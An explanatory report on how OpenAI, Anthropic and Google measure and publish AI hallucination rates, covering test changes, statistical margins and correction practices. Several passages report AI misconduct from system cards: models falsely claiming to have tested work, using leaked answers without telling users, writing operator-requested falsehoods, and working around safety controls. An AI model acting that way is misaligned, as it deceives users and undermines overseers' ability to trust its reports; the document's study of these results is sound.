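When a test saturates, the developer usually drops it, which ends the series more openly. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions from the GPT-6 Astra card for this reason. A developer can instead remove the easy questions, but this lowers every model's score. When OpenAI did this with StrongReject, a jailbreak test, it renamed the results "StrongReject filtered" so readers could see that the test had changed.

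### GPT-5's two rates on ordinary conversations

The hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking on ordinary ChatGPT conversations changed much more than o3's rate on SimpleQA. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the model's claims were false. In the GPT-5.2 card that December the figure was 1.1%, according to Aigazine.

OpenAI put the December rates in charts, and the text of the card doesn't mention 1.1%. That figure rests on a single undated Aigazine article, but it is probably right because other figures in the article match independent sources. The article reports that 8.8% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's replies had a major error, and OpenAI's launch post gives 91.2% of that model's answers as free of errors. The article's 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking matches Mashable's figure.

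The rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the share of the same model's replies with at least one major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A model that had simply become more accurate should have improved on both measures.

One likely explanation is that the December grader found more claims in each reply, either because it divided the text more finely or because the replies were longer. In August, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per reply, of which 0.34 were false on average. If it still made 0.34 false claims per reply in December, a rate of 1.1% would mean about 31 claims per reply. If the number of claims had instead stayed at 7.5, there would be only about 0.08 false claims per reply, and nearly all of them would have to be major errors, each in a different reply, which was far from the case in August.

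OpenAI may also have changed the prompts, the model version or the dividing line between minor and major errors. It repeated its note that values may vary slightly, but the difference here is fourfold. A reader who compared GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the August figure for GPT-5 would conclude that false claims had fallen by 82%. The December chart, which presents the models together, shows a fall of 27%.

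### Linking an old test to a new one

The simplest way to keep hallucination rates comparable over time is to use the same questions, grader, grading instructions and settings for every model. The developer then has to keep an old AI model running as the grader after better ones exist. Even so, a grader that searches the web will find different pages next year. Developers should save every reply so that when they adopt a better grader, they can regrade the old replies without running retired models.

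Frozen questions may leak, so the developer should keep some of them secret. Suppose it publishes half of a test and older models score about the same on both halves. If a new model does much better on the published half, it was probably trained on those questions. OpenAI used a related check in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. Outsiders can't verify results on secret questions, though, which is a good reason to publish the other half.

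Even a secret test can become too easy. Before dropping it, the developer should run the old and new tests on the same models and publish both sets of results. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5 card for its tests of disallowed content, and announced that it would soon stop publishing the older set. In the Astra card, it reports its health test scores with and without an adjustment for reply length, so readers can compare the unadjusted scores with older ones. It also reports the average length of the replies.

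The following invented figures show how a model that has taken both tests can link them.

| Model | Error rate on old test | Error rate on new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Not run |
| B | 10% | 40% |
| C | Not run | 30% |

Someone who saw only A's 20% and C's 30% would think that the models had got worse. But B, which took both tests, shows that the new one is much harder. On the new test C makes three quarters as many errors as B, so its estimated rate on the old test is

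10% × (30 ÷ 40) = 7.5%

By this estimate, errors have fallen by more than 60% since model A. The calculation assumes that the ratio between C's errors and B's would be the same on both tests. If each test had 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would put a margin of about 1.7 percentage points around the 7.5%, and any doubt about the assumption comes on top of that. (Linking by subtraction would give C a rate of zero on the old test, since it is 10 points better than B on the new one.)

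The assumption can fail badly when two tests measure different skills, as SimpleQA and the test on ordinary conversations do. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the SimpleQA rate fell from 46% to 40%. Applying the same ratio to o3's 12.7% false claims in ordinary conversations predicts 11.0% for gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI measured 4.5%. Linking works best when the new test has the same kind of questions and grading as the old one. Running two or three models on both tests is also wise, because if their ratios differ, the developer knows not to rely on any of those ratios.

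Linking the August and December rates for gpt-5-thinking is more reasonable, since both come from ordinary conversations. This puts GPT-5.2's 0.8% at about 3.3% on the August scale, or between 2.9% and 3.6% after allowing for rounding. False claims would then have fallen by roughly three quarters since o3, compared with 94% if the published figures are taken at face value. The estimate depends on Aigazine's 1.1% and on gpt-5-thinking not having changed between the two measurements.

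OpenAI's note about "latest versions" leaves that last point uncertain, and a record of versions would settle it. Developers should publish each rate with the exact versions of the model, grader and question set, the reasoning setting, the tools available and the date of the run. These records also help competitors make fair comparisons. When OpenAI listed the scores of Anthropic's models on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it noted that the scores reflected three changes to the test, which Anthropic had described in the Fable 5.1 card.

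When people disagree about the right setup, the tester can report results from more than one. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored about 63% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with a different set. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the foundation that runs the test will publish both results side by side in future.

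### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then took it down. It told Fortune first that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the test scores. OpenAI's X account posted the link at 3:32 p.m. and its chief executive, Sam Altman, did so at 3:50, but many people still got an error message. When the page became widely visible, several scores were different. Forlini reconstructed the changes from copies in an internet archive.

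| Time | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Astra's rate was still 4.2% in the fifth copy, from 3:11 p.m., so the lower figures first appeared in the next two hours. On 5 September, the post showed the original rates again, and their row of the table had no note about the change.

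An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most tests have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. This explains why a score might move, but not what OpenAI changed in this test or why it later reversed the change.

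Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, which suggests that OpenAI changed something the two tests shared, such as the grader or the set of questions. A grader that wrongly flagged fewer true statements, for example, would lower both rates by roughly similar amounts. Retesting Astra alone would have left Sol's rate unchanged. The revision also made Astra's relative advantage look larger, at 79% fewer errors than Sol instead of 66%, although the gap between their rates shrank slightly in percentage points.

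Some of the other changes also made Astra look better. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a hard mathematics test dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%, and had returned to 87.8% by 5 September. On the newer version of ExploitBench, however, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reduced Astra's lead. OpenAI explained that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and later restored the lower one. Two Anthropic models also gained between one and two points on a health test. The changes don't look like a consistent attempt to favour Astra, but a reader who visited the page once could have seen any of several results.

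It is also unclear what the 4.2% measures. OpenAI's post calls the test an "internal hallucination benchmark" and lists it among the alignment results. Its text says that, in one test, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is 2.9, so this may be the same test. If so, the figure Fortune reported as Astra's hallucination rate measures how often the model makes false statements about what it can do, and has little to do with wrong dates or invented citations. The hallucination section of the system card describes a different test, on user-flagged conversations.

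### Why the number of test items matters

Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions, and that a better score is good for marketing. They also complained that the card omits the number of test items. If the test is small, a change from 4.2% to 2% could be the kind of noise OpenAI described.

A test uses a sample of all the questions someone might ask, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different rate. For an error rate p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% margin is approximately

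1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a developer drew many samples and calculated this margin each time, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. OpenAI's 4.2% gives these results:

| Test items | 95% margin | Range | Errors at 4.2% | Errors at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 1.4% to 7.0% | About 8 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 3.0% to 5.4% | 42 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 3.6% to 4.8% | 210 | 100 |

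If the test had 200 items, the two rates for Astra differ by about four replies, which could easily be chance. If it had 5,000, they differ by 110 replies, and OpenAI must have changed something in the test. The comparison with Sol is safer because, even with 200 items per model, the gap between 4.2% and 12.2% is larger than chance would normally produce. Readers can believe that Astra did better on this test, but they can't be sure by how much.

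The formula is rough when a test produces only a handful of errors, and it accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, not for mistakes by the grader. It also gives the wrong margin of error for comparing two runs on the same questions, because the choice of questions affects both runs equally and the remaining variation comes from the model and the grader.

In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI calculated margins of error for its tests of dangerous capabilities by resampling a model's repeated attempts at each problem. It warned that these margins can be too narrow for very small tests, because they capture how much the model's results vary on the same problems but not how much the problems differ from one another.

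Choosing the best of several results also distorts a rate. OpenAI states in the Astra post that its scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort. If a model's true error rate is 5% at each of five settings, and the developer tests each setting on a separate sample of 500 items, the lowest of the five results will average about 3.9%. Using the same questions at every setting would reduce this effect, and naming the setting in advance would remove it.

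OpenAI publishes sample sizes for other tests. In the Astra card, it reports 1,810 attacks in one security test and gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. In the o3 card, it explains in a footnote that o4-mini's score of 0.93 for refusing extremist content came from only 30 prompts, 28 of which the model handled correctly. The hallucination section of the Astra card needs a similar explanation.

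### Change logs and correction notices

OpenAI handled changes to the Astra system card better than changes to the launch post. The card opens with a log of six entries, dated from 9 to 29 September. According to the 22 September entry, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and added an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions. The card still has the old results, so readers can compare the two. None of the entries mentions the hallucination rate, because the log covers only the card and OpenAI made the changes concerning that rate in the post.

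The log gives less detail about figures that OpenAI replaced. In another entry from 22 September, the company says it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because of a "misconfiguration". It repeats this in a notice above the table, but doesn't give the old scores or describe the fault in either place. Astra's score on the professional version of the test was 63.4% in the launch post and is now 64.7% in the card, so the correction apparently raised it by 1.3 points and increased Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. Readers can work this out only by checking the launch post. Similarly, an entry from 9 September records that OpenAI removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", but not what the chart showed.

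Older cards document their changes less fully. The web version of the GPT-5.2 card has no change log at the top, although OpenAI marked one section as added on 24 April 2026, more than four months after publication. A reader returning for the hallucination figures would have to scroll through the card to learn that it had changed.

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that he would like companies to report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score. A notice for the Astra post could have been as short as this one, in which the cause and the number of items are invented:

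> *We corrected this table on 4 September 2026.* From the afternoon of 3 September, it listed hallucination rates of 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol because we had left out replies that the grader marked "unsure". The correct rates, on 1,000 items, are 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra still makes fewer errors than Sol. The earlier version of this page remains available.

A correction notice should give the old and new values, how long the wrong values were published, the cause of the error, and whether the main finding still holds. It should appear beside the figure as well as in a log, because many readers go straight to the table. The developer should also correct any other document that repeats the figure, and keep the earlier version online so that people who quoted it can show where their number came from.

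If the old figure was a valid result from a different method, the developer should keep it and publish the new one next to it. Calling the change a correction would suggest that the old measurement was wrong, and deleting the old figure would remove the link between the two series.

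## How Anthropic reports hallucinations

When Anthropic tests a model on factual questions, it marks each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and charts all three shares. Readers can see whether a model improved by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often. Readers of OpenAI's o3 card had to work this out by subtraction. Anthropic was already using this method in November 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It has since added tests, redesigned one and dropped several.

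### Four sets of questions

The questions are closed-book, and a response counts as unsure if the model declines to answer. Anthropic describes the ideal as getting as many questions right and as few wrong as possible. Those aims can conflict, so Anthropic also reports the net score (correct minus incorrect) in its 2026 cards.

100Q-Hard is Anthropic's own set of niche questions, written by people to be difficult. SimpleQA Verified is Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis and covers about 40 economically important topics. ECLeKTic, also from Google, covers twelve languages. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so a model may have read about a subject in one language and have to answer in another.

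Claude Sonnet 4 graded Opus 4.5's answers on 100Q-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its answers on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. A grader might favour a model from its own family, and Anthropic reported a test for this in the Fable 5.1 card. It asked models to score transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each one. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of ten. A grader that just compares a name or date with a reference answer has even less room for favouritism, so this is a minor worry for the factual tests.

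### Invented hypotheses, missing files and pressure to lie

Anthropic tests separately for the other kinds of failure. For the false-premise test, it makes up concepts such as "the Martinez-Singh hypothesis of atoll succession", then asks about each one directly and in a way that assumes it is real.

Anthropic has changed how it scores this test. For Opus 4.5, in November, it counted a model as dishonest only if the model rejected the hypothesis when asked directly and then went along with it. A model that accepted the hypothesis both times passed because it was consistent. By June 2026, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic was reporting the share of hypotheses that a model rejected both times. A model that accepted every invented hypothesis would have had a perfect score under the earlier method and zero under the later one. The later measure is more useful to someone who wants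 to avoid false answers, but the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

The June card also has a version with science and mathematics problems, in which the user proposes a wrong answer. The user either suggests it or pushes the model to accept it, and Anthropic scores how often the model still reaches the right answer. Mythos 5 roughly tied with Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and both did better than the Opus models.

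Anthropic uses the two sets of 500 prompts described earlier to test how models handle missing tools and missing files. It tests for lying under pressure with the 904 prompts in the public part of MASK. The private part of MASK would better guard against models having seen the questions in training.

The table lists the tests in each card's honesty section.

| Card | Factual questions | False premises | Missing tools and files | MASK |
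|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience | Yes | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The same three and ECLeKTic | Yes, **redesigned** | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The same four | Yes, with science problems added | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | **AA-Omniscience only**, public part | **Dropped** | **Dropped** | Yes |

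### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

When Anthropic let Opus 4.5 reason at length, it gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on all three factual tests, with a gain of 11 percentage points on SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic reported alongside this gain that the model also tended to give more wrong answers on that test than its predecessors. Longer reasoning made the model decline fewer questions on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, so some of the extra right answers came with extra wrong ones. Anthropic concluded that it was still far from eliminating factual hallucinations in models working without tools.

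Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made a much larger jump. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial online summary of the model's system card, gives many of the values from the charts. In the table below, the incorrect share for 100Q-Hard and the correct share for ECLeKTic come from subtraction, and dashes mark values missing from the summary. The last column is based on Anthropic's descriptions of its later models.

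| Test | Opus 4.6, correct | Mythos Preview, correct | Mythos Preview, incorrect | Mythos Preview, unsure | Correct share of later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | 41% | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | Mythos 5 higher |
| SimpleQA Verified | 46% | 70.2% | – | – | Mythos 5 within one point |
| AA-Omniscience | – | 70.8% | – | – | Mythos 5 higher, Mythos 5.1 higher again |
| ECLeKTic | – | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | Mythos 5 higher |

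Mythos Preview behaved very differently on the two tests for which the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers are all available. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 68% of the time on 100Q-Hard and 18% of the time on ECLeKTic, and declined to answer the rest. Publishing only the ECLeKTic result could make the model look cautious, while publishing only the 100Q-Hard result could make it look prone to guessing. A model's rate of guessing on one test is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

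The 100Q-Hard figures deserve some caution. Anthropic's descriptions of the test don't include the number of questions. If there are 100, as the name suggests, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from the choice of questions alone. A single run of 100 questions can't produce a score of 60.1%, so Anthropic may have asked each one several times, but repetition doesn't make a small set of questions more representative. The test is also private, so outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the reference answers are right.

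On the redesigned false-premise test, Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the premises both times, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6. It scored 95.4% on MASK, up from 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and equal to Opus 4.5.

### Opus 4.8 declines and Mythos 5 answers

The next three models in the series were Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 raised its net scores mainly by declining to answer when it was unsure, while Mythos 5 raised them by answering more questions correctly. Mythos 5 had a higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four factual tests, but Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on three of them. On those three, Mythos 5 gave about as many wrong answers as Mythos Preview.

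Which model is better depends on the work. Someone brainstorming quiz questions would want Mythos 5, because they can check its answers and will get more good ones. Someone filling in a database that nobody will check might prefer Opus 4.8, which leaves more gaps but enters fewer falsehoods. A net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer, would have put Mythos 5 ahead for both users. Although it was launching Mythos 5, Anthropic stated in the text that Opus 4.8 did better on wrong answers, which it called the most direct measure of factual hallucination.

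A ranking by Artificial Analysis shows the same trade-off. Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Mythos 5 regressed most clearly on prompts with missing material. The table gives the share of these prompts on which each model hallucinated. Anthropic reports the share without a hallucination, so a reported 87% appears in the table as 13%. The figures for models before Mythos Preview come from the unofficial summary.

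| Model | Tool unavailable | File or other reference missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 65% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 74% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 19% |
| Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

The failure rate fell from 74% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had chosen these prompts because Opus 4.6 failed on them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. The selection can't explain the whole improvement, since Opus 4.5 also failed on 65% of the prompts, though Opus 4.5 is closely related to Opus 4.6 and might well fail on the same ones.

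When prompts referred to missing files or other missing references, Mythos 5 made something up on about 90 of 500, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview. The increase is far larger than chance would explain, and it makes Mythos 5's rate nearly as high as Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which helps on factual questions and hurts when the material it needs is missing. This fits the factual results, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did no worse than Mythos Preview when a tool was unavailable. The way the model handles missing attachments in particular may have changed, perhaps in training.

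Anthropic reported this regression plainly in the honesty section, with percentages, but did not mention it in the executive summary. For a company planning to have the model process thousands of emailed documents, this result would matter more than almost any other from the factual tests.

In the summary of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released three weeks after Mythos 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6. This description, like OpenAI's adverbs, doesn't show how large the improvement was.

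### Mythos 5.1

In September, Anthropic reported unfavorable results for Mythos 5.1 in the executive summary of its system card. On closed-book questions, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. It is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

The net score on AA-Omniscience was 0.57, meaning that the correct share exceeded the incorrect share by 57 percentage points. Anthropic shows the shares themselves only in a chart. The same net score could mean 57% correct, none wrong and 43% unsure, or 78.5% correct, 21.5% wrong and none unsure.

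Anthropic didn't print the three percentages that would make an estimate unnecessary, but its comparisons between models narrow the range. Mythos 5 answered more questions correctly than Mythos Preview, which got 70.8% right, and Mythos 5.1 answered more correctly than Mythos 5. If the questions were about equally hard each time, Mythos 5.1 got at least 71% right and therefore between 14% and 21.5% wrong. That would mean it got roughly 16% to 22% of the questions it tried to answer wrong. The assumption is shaky, because Anthropic described the test as covering 42 topics in June and 41 in September, when it specified that it had used the public part.

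Mythos 5.1's MASK score fell because the model more readily writes what an operator's instructions call for. It denied the moon landing, wrote that aliens built the pyramids and repeated conspiracy theories about Denver's airport, having classed these falsehoods as "low-harm".

How much this matters depends on who is reading. If a novelty app offers conspiracy theories and its users know that, nobody is deceived. But users normally can't see an operator's instructions, so someone who asks a customer service bot a sincere question could get an answer the model had already identified as false. Few adults would believe the examples Anthropic gives, but it is less reassuring that the model itself decides which falsehoods are harmless.

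Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates less than previously released models". This finding comes from an automated behavioural audit of about 4,100 investigations per model, in which two other AI models act out simulated situations with the model being tested. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than earlier models to misreport files, tool results or what the user had said, or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. These simulations resemble real use of an AI agent more closely than quiz questions do. But Anthropic reports the results as average scores on a scale that goes up to ten, so readers can't tell what share of conversations contained a hallucination.

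The audit also can't show whether Anthropic has fixed the problem with missing attachments. Its measure of input hallucination combines that kind of error with several others, and Anthropic left the 500-prompt test out of the September card. OpenAI did much the same when it dropped PersonQA after o3's bad result. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as preferring more realistic tests, but a model had just failed on 18% of the prompts, so the test was not yet too easy, and running it again would have taken little effort.

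The September card includes one new test relevant to whether users can trust a model's account of its work. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for instance in a newer version of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so less often, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Hallucination rates don't include omissions like this one or the blocked work in OpenAI's latest tests.

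Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the system card's contents list, which includes a section on honesty. Anyone comparing that section's results with September's should first check that Anthropic used the same part of AA-Omniscience, and whether the section includes the missing-attachment test.

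### When the chart is the only record

Because Anthropic puts most of its factual results in charts, a labelling mistake can reverse a finding. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a LessWrong post, describes a chart in the Mythos Preview card that gave the model a "dishonesty rate" of 80.0%, the highest of any model shown. A second chart seemed to show that the model hallucinated the most. In both cases, the title and surrounding text suggested the opposite. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for problems with the charts, it flagged the dishonesty chart first.

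The June card shows that the second chart was mislabeled, though its numbers were correct. In it, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 85% and 94% of the prompts in the two missing-context sets, which matches the bars that had looked like hallucination rates. The change log that Anthropic (2026) added to the Mythos Preview card the day after publication lists four sets of corrections, none of them to these charts.

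Chart errors recur in these documents. Anthropic's change logs record a chart in the Opus 4.5 card that showed scores from the wrong part of a test, and several in the Fable 5 card that were labeled with the wrong model. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 charts two days after the card's release. It deserves credit for logging the corrections, but a reader who sees a bar that looks wrong has no printed number to check it against, and a search engine or AI assistant that reads only the text won't find the figures.

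Anthropic also switches between measuring success and measuring failure. Its June card charted the share of MASK prompts on which the model lied, while its September card charted the share on which the model stayed honest. Readers comparing the two cards have to notice that a taller bar is bad in the first and good in the second.

### Quiz questions and ordinary use

None of these honesty sections gives a hallucination rate for ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Mythos 5.1 got about a sixth of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. Customers who ask easier questions and use web search will probably see far fewer errors, but the cards don't show how many fewer.

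Anthropic could probably measure how often its models hallucinate in real use. It already monitors how its own staff use its models, and reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It could use the same monitoring to count responses that misreport a file or invent a source. Staff at an AI company aren't typical users, but the result would be a share of responses from real work.

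For now, Anthropic describes individual cases. The Fable 5 card lists ways in which Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers. In one case, it reported testing its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. An engineering manager will learn more from these cases than from a score on niche trivia, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

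Users also don't always get their answers from the model that Anthropic tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored within a point of each other on two tests of whether they would admit to being an AI, as expected of two versions of one model. But when a question to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps touches on certain topics in biology or cybersecurity, a safeguard can send it to an Opus model and notify the user. At launch that was Opus 4.8, which declined more questions than Mythos 5 and got fewer wrong on most of the factual tests. A biologist using Fable 5 might therefore have seen a different mix of right answers, wrong answers and refusals than Anthropic's charts show.

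## What Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers publish

Google usually publishes only the share of questions that its models get right, while Anthropic also charts the shares they get wrong and decline. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship model at the time, answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test measures what a model knows without web search, and Google gave the same measure for both models, so the improvement is clear. But the accuracy score doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly and how many it declined.

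Those possibilities are very different for a user. Every row of this table describes a model with 72.1% accuracy.

| What the model does when it lacks the right answer | Wrong-answer rate | Abstentions | Error rate on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 27.9% | 0% |
| Guesses a fifth of the time | 5.6% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Guesses 91% of the time | 25.4% | 2.5% | 26.0% |

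The 91% comes from a real model, Gemini 3 Flash, which is a faster model in the same family. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reports that Artificial Analysis found Flash to be the most accurate model it had ever tested. But when Flash didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time. As Vice pointed out, that doesn't mean 91% of Flash's answers were false. Someone who saw only the accuracy score would have thought Flash was the safest choice for looking up facts.

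### Working out the wrong answers

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers can recover the missing figure from two of Google's own publications. The researchers at Google who made SimpleQA Verified score it by F1, the same F-score that OpenAI used for the original test, and Haas and colleagues reported an F1 of 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If C is accuracy and W is the wrong-answer rate, the harmonic mean simplifies to

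F1 = 2C ÷ (1 + C + W)

Rearranging this gives the share of questions the model attempted:

C + W = (2C ÷ F1) − 1 = (2 × 0.545 ÷ 0.556) − 1 ≈ 0.96

So Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only about 4% of the questions and got about 42% of the full set wrong. Google published the two scores three months apart, and they may come from different runs. If accuracy in the earlier run were half a point higher or lower, the estimate of wrong answers would move by a little over one point.

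This also allows a rough comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, which got 72.1% of the questions right and so can't have been wrong on more than 27.9%. Wrong answers therefore fell by at least about a third. A high accuracy score limits how many answers can be false, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro had become better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly or could simply answer more questions correctly. Mashable reported in May 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro had a low "hedging rate", which suggests that it seldom declined and that most of the 27.9% were wrong answers.

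Readers could have calculated Gemini 3 Pro's wrong-answer rate in the same way if Google had published an F1 score alongside the model's accuracy, though publishing the rate itself would have made the calculation unnecessary.

### Google's FACTS benchmark

Google has also built a broader test, the FACTS Benchmark Suite. Its four parts cover visual understanding, internal knowledge, web search and text-based evidence, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. The research paper separates faithfulness to material the user provides from knowledge of the world, which the model can draw from memory or the web, according to VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling*. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 distinction between closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations. FACTS scores each part separately, so readers can see how a model does with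 and without search.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports all its main scores as accuracy figures with 95% margins, and its overall FACTS Score is the average of four parts. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%. It scored 69.0% on sticking to a supplied text, with a margin of 2.1 points, but only 46.1% on questions about images. Its scores for memory and search must therefore average about 80%. The overall score could easily mislead a company that wants a model to read photographs of damaged cars, because the image score is the relevant one.

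Google again compared the new model with its predecessor, reporting that Gemini 3 Pro cut the error rate by 55% on the search part of FACTS and by 35% on the part that tests memory. Since FACTS measures accuracy, "error rate" presumably covers every question the model didn't get right, including any it declined. A model can lower this error rate by guessing more. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40. If its successor guesses at those 40 and gets 10 right, the error rate falls from 40% to 30%, a cut of a quarter, but the number of false answers rises from none to 30.

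Google's model came first on a test that Google wrote, so the result should be read with some caution. But Google averages the scores over public and private questions, so outsiders can repeat part of the test, and a model can't do well on the private part by memorising published answers. Google also reported that every model it evaluated scored below 70% overall, with its own failing almost a third of the test, and that scores on images were generally the lowest.

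### Google's model cards

Google's model cards disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has more essential information than earlier cards, according to its introduction, but Mashable found only one mention of hallucinations in it. Mashable also reported that Google didn't publish hallucination, honesty or sycophancy rates for its latest models. A Google spokesperson replied that more information about safety evaluations would follow with the rest of the Gemini 3.5 series, which Google expected to release in June.

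The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, from that May, gives scores for several models on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. For the new model's known limitations, Google refers readers to the card for the older Gemini 3 Flash, which guessed 91% of the time in the outside test. The older card doesn't tell customers whether the new model guesses as often.

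By September, Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) listed hallucinations as a general limitation. Google Cloud similarly warns in its documentation that Gemini models "might lack grounding and factuality". These warnings are true of every language model, so nobody could use them to choose between two models or to decide how many answers to check.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) warns that its results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards. OpenAI's readers could have used a similar warning when GPT-5's rate on ordinary conversations changed from 4.5% to 1.1%.

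The Gemini 4 models came out in the autumn of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is detailed on the dangers that worry governments most. Its first 90 pages mostly cover misuse and loss of control, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and none of the headings in those pages concerns factual errors. The alignment assessment that follows opens with specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose, along with cheating and overreach. These are serious failures for an AI agent, but a model that avoids them all can still make factual errors, such as inventing a court case.

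Google hasn't always published a card promptly. A copy of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page from 23 November lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. Neon had gone on sale to developers only a few days earlier, and Google may have added the missing cards since or treat one card as covering several models.

According to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Google claimed that Neon had the lowest hallucination rate so far in internal tests on Antigravity, the company's programming tool. The report gives no number, so readers can't tell how far the rate fell or what Google counted as a hallucination. In a programming tool, a hallucination might be a call to a function that doesn't exist or a false report that the code works, and a low rate of such errors would be little evidence that the model gets dates and names right.

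Publishing a hallucination rate might well have helped Google. About two weeks earlier, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) had reported that benchmarks ranked Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate.

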